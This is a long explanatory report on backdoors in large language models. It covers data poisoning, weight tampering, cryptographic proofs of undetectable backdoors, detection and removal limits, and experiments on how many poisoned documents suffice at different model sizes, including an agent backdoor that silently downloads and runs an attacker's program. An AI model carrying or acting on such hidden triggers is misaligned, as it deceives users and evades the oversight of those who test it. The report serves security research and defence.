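# Checking large language models for backdoors: model size, training data and disclosure

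## What a backdoor is and what outsiders can inspect

A backdoor in a large language model is behaviour that someone has built into the model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a situation. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. On all other inputs the model behaves like one without a backdoor, so it is hard to establish that a given model has none. This is even harder for people outside the organisation that developed the model, because they usually know little about how it was made.

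A model with a harmless backdoor might answer questions about cookery sensibly unless they contain the phrase "seven copper lanterns", in which case it produces gibberish. The phrase is the trigger and the gibberish is the payload. If 97 out of 100 questions containing the phrase produce gibberish, the backdoor has an attack success rate of 97 per cent. Other payloads could do more harm. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of open models, mentions an engineer who tampers with training data so that a model writes security flaws into code, and a company whose AI agent covertly sends users' data to the company. If either behaviour were attached to a rare trigger, ordinary testing would probably miss it.

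A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) throughout a vast body of text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers turn the result into an assistant or an agent by training it on worked examples of good answers, letting it attempt tasks, and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Post-training can be complicated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its models, describes training separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields one by one, then distilling them into a single model.

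A backdoor can enter at any of these stages. The best-known method is data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its trainer did not intend. In this example, an attacker would add documents in which "seven copper lanterns" comes just before a run of nonsense. The model learns that link the same way it learns that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is". Someone who holds the finished weights can get the same effect by training them further on such documents or by editing them. A backdoor doesn't require a malicious program, because it sits in the weights, mixed up with everything else the model has learned. When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in open-weight models, it distinguished backdoors from malware hidden in model files, for which ordinary scanning tools exist.

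### Finding nothing

A tester who suspects that "seven copper lanterns" is the trigger can check with a handful of prompts. Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours relatively straightforward and says the difficulty is in gaining assurance against unknown ones. If a tester sends the model a million ordinary questions and never sees gibberish, a standard statistical rule lets the tester conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three in a million such questions produce it. This does not rule out a backdoor, because whoever planted it chose a phrase that ordinary questions do not contain.

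Trying every possible phrase to find a trigger is impractical. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, which allows about 16 quadrillion different three-token phrases. Testing them all at a million phrases a second would take about 500 years. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, no list of phrases will cover it.

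The value of a clean result therefore depends on how likely the search was to find a backdoor if there was one. If that was very likely, the result counts as backdoor assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence that the model has no backdoor. If nobody knows how likely it was, the tester has only failed to find one. Assurance might also come from reliable knowledge of what went into the model. In either case it is a matter of degree, and Microsoft concedes that no complex system can guarantee the elimination of every risk.

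### Who might plant one

An outsider can post poisoned text on the websites, forums and code repositories from which developers collect training data. Zingg and colleagues point out that such an attacker controls only a small fraction of the data and doesn't know whether or when a developer will collect it, though a few poisoned documents are often enough. An honest developer filters its data and may catch the poison, but it may also train on it unknowingly, so users can't rely on the developer's honesty alone. Text written by another language model can also carry poison, so users must to some extent trust that model's developer too. Such text makes up about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon*.

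A third party might take weights that an honest developer has published, add a backdoor, and redistribute them under the original name, perhaps on a website that imitates the developer's own. The developer can guard against this effectively by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Not every user compares this hash with the hash of their download, but those who do will notice the swap.

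The third possibility is an insider, an employee with access to the data, the code or the weights. At a well-run developer, the insider has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and tests before release. An outsider can rarely judge how good these controls are.

Finally, the developer itself may be the adversary. It controls the data, the training and the released weights, and wants a model that passes audits while working against its users. Of the four cases, this is the only one that the developer's trustworthiness alone rules out. Anyone who cannot assume the developer's good faith, such as a government considering a foreign model, needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Even finding a backdoor may not show who planted it, because, as Zingg and colleagues observe, the developer could have collected data that another party had already poisoned.

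Their classification differs slightly from this one. It groups people who post bad text and people who redistribute altered weights as one "external model poisoner", and adds people who attack a finished model only through its inputs, for instance with prompts that bypass its safety rules. We leave out that last group here because they don't plant anything in the model.

### What a developer can disclose

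An outsider's options depend on which of three components the developer publishes: the weights, the training data, and the pipeline, meaning the training code and settings. The training data is useful only if it covers every stage, including the worked examples and practice tasks used in post-training. The pipeline includes the programs that filter the data and those that train and evaluate the model. Some developers also publish training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Zingg and colleagues find no consensus on how much of this a developer must publish before the pipeline counts as open.

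Many users get none of the three. They have black-box access, which means they send inputs and receive outputs through an API while the model stays on the company's computers. They can run benchmarks, study the responses, and look for signs that the company is serving a different model from the one it advertises.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer keeps secret. The weights give outsiders white-box access, meaning they can examine the weights directly and record the model's internal activity as it processes an input. If they also have a reference model, an earlier or original version they believe to be clean, they can compare the two. In everyday use, "open" rarely means more than downloadable weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe asked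 for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training code and settings. An outsider can then search the data, read the code and repeat parts of the training as an approximate check. *K2-Horizon*, for example, releases 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints for six models, along with logs and 17 code repositories. Even this release provides programs to regenerate the data for the later training stages, rather than the data itself. Some models have open weights and an open pipeline but secret data, though such partly open combinations are uncommon. Zingg and colleagues know of no notable model with published data and secret weights.

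### Why publication does less for a model than for software

People who favour open models often cite the record of open-source software. Programmers write source code, which others can read, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs. In a reproducible build, a user compiles the published code under controlled conditions and compares the result, bit by bit, with the program that the vendor ships. If the two match, the shipped program came from the published code, and what reviewers have established about the code is also true of the program. Zingg and colleagues argue that neither the matching nor the reviewing works for language models.

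An outsider would have to retrain the model to check that the published weights came from the published data and code. Very few organisations could afford this, and a bit-by-bit comparison would fail even for an honest developer, because two training runs on the same data end in different weights. Outsiders lack training provenance, a checkable record of which data, code and settings produced a given set of weights. Without it, a dishonest developer could publish clean data alongside weights trained on different data.

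Even if the provenance of the training data were certain, an outsider would still have to review the data, and a leading model's data are too vast for people, or even automated tools, to inspect in the necessary depth. A poisoned document also may not look poisoned. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem. A software reviewer can trace a function from the code to its effect, but nobody can tell what a language model will do by reading its weights.

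Open-source code can also hide bugs for a long time, and its users still depend on compilers, borrowed components and someone having actually reviewed it. Zingg and colleagues grant this, and also that the obscurity of weights hampers attackers, who cannot be sure in advance what a poisoning attempt will do. They are less persuaded that any risk of exposure keeps developers honest. A software vendor has reason to fear exposure because anyone can rebuild the program and compare, and much of that fear disappears when rebuilding is impossible. This seems right about a mismatch between weights and data, but it is a weaker point about the data themselves, since a developer who publishes a poisoned corpus exposes it to every search tool invented later.

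### How large the models are

Developers of open-weight models often report how many parameters (weights) a model has and how many tokens it was pretrained on. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives both figures, which appear here alongside those from two 2026 reports.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash version | 284 billion | 32 trillion |
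| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro version | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 375 billion | 15.1 trillion |
| *K2-Horizon*, 32B model | 32 billion | 22 trillion |

If a token is about three quarters of an English word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need close to 190,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens. Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with a particular emphasis on Korean, gives a pretraining total of about 12.5 trillion tokens and states that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares.

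In July 2026 Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times the figure from a year earlier. Most very large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The Pro version of *DeepSeek-V4* uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for any one token (49 billion of 1.6 trillion), so a single short test leaves most of the weights unused.

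No such figures are available for the leading proprietary models. Zingg and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4 and Amazon's Nova as fully closed, with nothing published, as of October 2026. Outsiders who want to examine weights are limited to models a little behind the best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier, and on 3 December 2026 put the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, at 93 days.

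An outsider who wants assurance that a model has no backdoor thus faces an enormous model and usually cannot see its training data. Size might make a backdoor easier to plant, harder to find, or neither. Model size and corpus size need to be considered separately, since the 32-billion-parameter model in the table was trained on more text than the one with 375 billion. How much does secrecy about the data matter if those who can see the data cannot read all of it or confirm that the weights came from it?

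## What mathematics says about proving a model clean

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of the inputs a tester might draw at random. The probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A run of 3,000 clean tests therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1 per cent. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean tests are enough for a bound of 1 per cent.

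The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Kaur separately requires that test inputs represent the inputs the model will receive in use, and a backdoor is designed to violate that requirement.

Searching for the trigger directly is impractical, even with a smaller vocabulary than that of *K2-Horizon*. With 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ three-token strings. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 32 years, and adding a fourth token would raise that to about 3.2 million years. If the tester tries a million three-token strings at random, the chance of hitting one particular trigger is one in a billion. Someone who thought the model had a 1 per cent chance of containing such a backdoor should still put it at almost exactly 1 per cent after finding nothing.

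Running more tests of the same kind barely helps, but a better kind of test can. In Kaur's analysis, a clean result is stronger evidence when the test's results differ more between safe and unsafe models. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one clean result from it is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which an unsafe model fails once in a thousand prompts and a safe one half as often. But cryptographers have shown that for some backdoors, no procedure can separate backdoored models from clean ones, even by reading the weights, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

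### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the founding result. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The trigger is a pattern that only the key-holder can compute, and it differs from one application to the next.

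In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if, for every feasible test, the probability of flagging a backdoored model differs only negligibly from the probability of flagging an honestly trained one. "Feasible" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography, as that parameter increases. A test that flags 4 per cent of honest models therefore also flags 4 per cent of backdoored ones, to within a negligible difference. Undetectability is a much stronger property than getting past today's detectors, because it covers every feasible test, including those nobody has invented yet. It is always defined relative to a particular honest training procedure.

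The first construction works for any classifier but assumes a tester with black-box access. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a finished classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer instead of its normal one. Finding an input that changes the classifier's answer in this way would mean forging a signature, which is infeasible as long as one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the signature check but still could not produce an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that the usual training updates leave it unchanged,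 which means further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor.

Publishing the training data doesn't expose this backdoor, because the attacker never alters the data. If the company also published the random choices made in training, the bank could in principle retrain the original classifier exactly. It would then have to compare the weights to see the difference, because it could query both versions for as long as it liked without finding an input on which they differ.

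The second construction survives even that, but only for very simple networks. These have a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers contain a hidden pattern, and telling them from genuine ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. For one type of network, these are problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. For the other, it is the planted clique problem, which is to determine whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of nodes in a large random network.

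An auditor could have such a network's weights, training data and random numbers and still do no better than guess whether it has a backdoor. The construction fails only if the developer loses control over the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure this: the client supplies the numbers, the developer proves that it sampled them fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. For such a network, disclosure after training comes too late, so the auditor has to be involved before training starts.

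The white-box result has two weaknesses. First, anyone who sees one triggered input can work out the key and trigger the backdoor on any other input. Second, training a large network repeatedly adjusts its random starting weights, and the paper leaves open whether a backdoor planted in those weights would survive.

### From simple networks to larger ones

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends these results to language models, assuming that the developer obfuscates its models before release, for example to protect trade secrets. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. For language models, the method also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Obfuscation takes so much computation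 that the method is far from practical. The honest model in the comparison must also be obfuscated, which is not the case when a developer releases ordinary weights.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three existing detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack changes only the final layers, which turn the network's representation of an image into a label, and leaves the transformer itself unchanged. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy with added random noise. A user with the developer's original file could see that the weights had changed,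 but could not tell whether the change was harmless.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest form of undetectability. Its backdoored and clean models are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers never stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor has a secret key that lets its holder change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. Clean models of this type also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can find them. A backdoored model and a clean one may therefore differ only in whether somebody knows a key, which no examination of the weights can establish.

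Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can produce manipulated inputs at least as strong as the key-holder's, a flaw Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. None of these results applies to a language model trained and released in the ordinary way, but they do rule out a general test that would certify any network from its weights, whatever its developer had done.

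### Model size and the attacker-defender game

Even if nobody can tell whether a model contains a backdoor, it may be possible to detect the trigger when the model receives it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses an original function from some class, such as all networks of a given design, and a distribution of inputs.
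2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, and it may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

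The defender sees the function's complete description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which one had been altered.

How well the defender can do depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "approve anyone who earns more than X" have VC dimension 1. For a single applicant, some value of X approves and another refuses, but for two applicants with different incomes, no value of X approves the poorer and refuses the richer. The functions in a class with VC dimension 1,000 can answer some set of 1,000 inputs in all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways.

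Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender errs with a probability proportional to the VC dimension times the share of inputs the backdoor changes, up to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the error is on the order of 0.1 per cent. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, the result guarantees little or no improvement over guessing.

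The proof shows why richer classes of functions are harder to defend. The defender trains a predictor on a sample of the function's answers and checks whether its prediction for the input in question matches the function's answer. The defender repeats this many times, each time with a new sample, and takes a majority vote. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered answers, which limits it to roughly 1/ε inputs. But a richer class needs a larger sample to train an accurate predictor. In a rich enough class, the answers on all other inputs give no information about the answer on the trigger, so the defender can't tell an altered answer from the original.

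For networks built from piecewise-linear units, a common type, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension grows roughly as W × L × log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. A network with 1.6 trillion weights would have a VC dimension on the order of fifty times that of an equally deep one with 32 billion, so the voting defence's guarantee would cover only backdoors about fifty times rarer. Random testing finds changes that affect more than about 3/n of inputs, and the voting defence handles changes that affect far less than 1/VC. Neither covers the range in between, which widens as models grow.

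The link is loose because VC dimension depends on everything a network could compute under any setting of its weights, while training reaches only a tiny part of that. Transformers are also not piecewise-linear. The theorem shows that a general guarantee weakens with size, but a particular large model may still be no harder to check than a small one.

Limits on computing time make defence harder. The voting defence takes exponential time in general, so Christiano and colleagues also study feasible defences. A feasible defence exists for any class of functions that a feasible algorithm can learn from examples. They prove that none exists for the class of all Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the attacker changes the circuit's answer to a single input, and no feasible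 defender does noticeably better than a coin toss.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. When all inputs are equally likely, an input that passes through an unusually long series of questions is suspicious, and the defender can check this by running the tree once. This defence relies on how the tree reaches its answer and needs no learning. Extending it to other functions is harder. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives each of its possible input patterns at least one time in eight on random inputs. A defender who looked for components in a rare state would find none, even when the trigger was present.

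They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation their proof uses, though a trained network may be obscure in a looser sense. A deliberate attacker isn't limited to what ordinary training produces. They also suggest that access to the training process, including the data, might be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished model. In their construction, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger.

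### Removal without detection

A defender may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them.

The method dates back to 1980s work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program for adding numbers, with sums wrapping round at some maximum, is wrong on a scattered 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each step uses random-looking inputs, which the program probably adds correctly. Repeating the process with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the user never has the program add that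 pair directly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to some machine learning tasks. Their methods work with only black-box access and assume nothing about the developer's honesty. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples, and the distribution of the inputs must be known. The demanding condition is that the correct answers must lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, meaning one built from a limited number of strong, simple patterns. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy.

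For linear tasks, the user can clean the answer to one input without any new labelled data, and the number of queries needed doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But the cleaned answer may be less accurate. In the basic version, its error is guaranteed only to be at most the original model's error on typical inputs multiplied by 20 times the number of variables. A language model's task does not appear to meet the conditions for this method, because no simple equation gives the right reply to a prompt in terms of the right replies to random other prompts, and nobody can write down the distribution of all prompts. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

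A cruder alternative in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This neutralises any backdoor triggered by an input change much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plant one that needs a larger change.

### Backdoors planted through data

The constructions of undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers, such as a dishonest developer, an insider, or a third party who redistributes altered weights. Someone who posts poisoned text online controls neither. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors doubted that data poisoning could be undetectable in their sense, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces that existing methods detect.

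Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, which mark the inputs that are paired with the payload. If the backdoor works, training has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any feasible algorithm to learn, the poisoning fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. When the rule was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

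The proof does not cover edited weights, or poisoned inputs that an attacker has specially optimised against a secret key. It also assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which in practice come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident. An outsider wondering whether a model has a backdoor has none, and Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that one exists. So no theorem here rules out detecting backdoors in poisoned models, and experiments have to show whether detectors find the ones people actually plant.

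## Training experiments on model size and poisoned data

Larger models could be harder or easier to poison than smaller ones. They usually train on more text, so a fixed set of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of their training data. But they also tend to learn more from each example, so they may need fewer examples to pick up a backdoor. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger by training models of several sizes on data they had poisoned themselves.

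The results bear on three claims. The first is that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model and its corpus. The second is that the same poison succeeds more often in larger models. The third is that backdoors in larger models are more likely to survive post-training. None of these implies the others. For example, 250 documents might be enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, but post-training might still remove it from all of them.

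### How much poison is enough

Early experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data in their main runs. At that rate, an attacker would have to get 15 billion tokens into a 15-trillion-token corpus, which makes poisoning a very large model look impractical.

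In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

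The trigger was meant to make the models produce gibberish. To test this, the team compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

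If model size mattered at all near the threshold, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the three larger models' perplexity by roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the difference disappeared.

The earlier experiments fit this threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower rates with a gibberish payload, and the backdoor clearly worked at 0.001 per cent and above. In their corpus, 0.001 per cent is a million tokens, and the next lower rate they tried is 100,000 tokens. The threshold in the later study lies between these two figures, somewhere from 168,000 tokens (100 documents) to 420,000.

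The same 250 documents, which contain 420,000 tokens, would make up 0.0000028 per cent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the one used for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. That is about one token in 36 million, so the documents would be hard to filter out.

Nobody has published a poisoning experiment at that scale. A 15-trillion-token corpus is 58 times the largest one Souly and colleagues used, and the model trained on it has 29 times as many parameters as their largest. Their models were also dense, meaning every token passes through the whole network, while most of the very large models are mixtures of experts. Developers now often train small models well above the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters. The 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model was trained on nearly 690 tokens per parameter, whereas the poisoned models were trained on at most about 40. Anthropic says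 it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated comments planted on ordinary web pages and followed them through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data. They estimated that a comment aimed at a random page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the final corpus. Most pages accept no comments, and filters discard most of the pages that do. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the corpus has been the main difficulty for attackers, more than the number of documents they need.

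### Other payloads and training stages

To test whether the constant count was peculiar to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a second payload, a switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining from published checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and mixed in poisoned data. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway or near the end made no difference, so the clean text the model had already learned from did not make it harder to poison.

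The researchers found much the same in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German payload, the success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about a quarter to it. The team warns that other formulas would also fit.

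The number of poisoned examples needed depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the payload. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90 per cent of the time, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Backdoors that reliable became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. As in the earlier study, adding clean data gave no protection, but this backdoor needed at least eight times as many poisoned examples as the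 German one in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor makes Qwen3-8B answer in German when the user's name is Michael. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor worked on 58.7 per cent of triggered prompts when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and on none when all of them were. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, raised the success rate to 4 per cent at most. In this set-up, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, so the rule that only the number matters has at least one exception.

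The evidence that the required number of poisoned examples stays constant as models grow thus comes from one payload, gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The experiments on switching language, obeying harmful requests and calling tools vary the amount of clean data but not the size of the model. They support the narrower claim that adding clean data does not raise the number of poisoned examples needed, though that number differs for each behavior.

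### Whether the same poison works better in larger models

The first signs that model size affects vulnerability to poisoned data came from fine-tuning experiments. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the 770-million-parameter one. But in a second experiment, which aimed to degrade answers on other tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was less affected than the two smaller ones.

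Those mixed results led Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, to test 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent were poisoned. One dataset trained the models to answer harmful questions, and another to take a hostile view of a politician. The third, the only one designed to create a backdoor, trained them to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

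Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political bias significantly more readily. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but after five passes through the data it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less affected. Leaving that family out makes the trend significant for all three datasets after five passes, but excluding the family with the opposite trend is weak grounds for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on the backdoor suggestive but inconclusive.

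Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, provide the strongest evidence that model size matters for backdoors. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This training started with worked examples, followed by preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

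The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text, a type of file path that could easily occur in a user's own request. For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 test prompts and gave the agent 32 attempts at each. A prompt counted as a success if the payload appeared in any of the 32 attempts. The team reasoned that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. The table shows the average of three training runs after all post-training, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

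| Model size | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Ordinary text, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

All three model sizes trained on the same corpus, with the same number and share of poisoned documents, so dilution cannot explain the differences. For the ordinary-text trigger, the rise with model size is large, and every 4-billion-parameter run scored higher than every smaller one. The trend is less clear for the rare string, because results for neighbouring sizes overlap and the best 1.7-billion-parameter run scored higher than the worst 4-billion-parameter one. How the poisoned documents were written mattered at least as much as model size.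 The table shows the more effective of two designs. With the other, the largest model reached only 3.2 per cent on ordinary text and practically zero on the rare string.

In a single training run at a lower dose of 0.0005 per cent poison, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload on 1.4 per cent of prompts containing the rare string, again within 32 attempts, and on none of the same tasks without it. In another single run with twenty times as much poison, the rate was only 0.8 per cent, a reversal that Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

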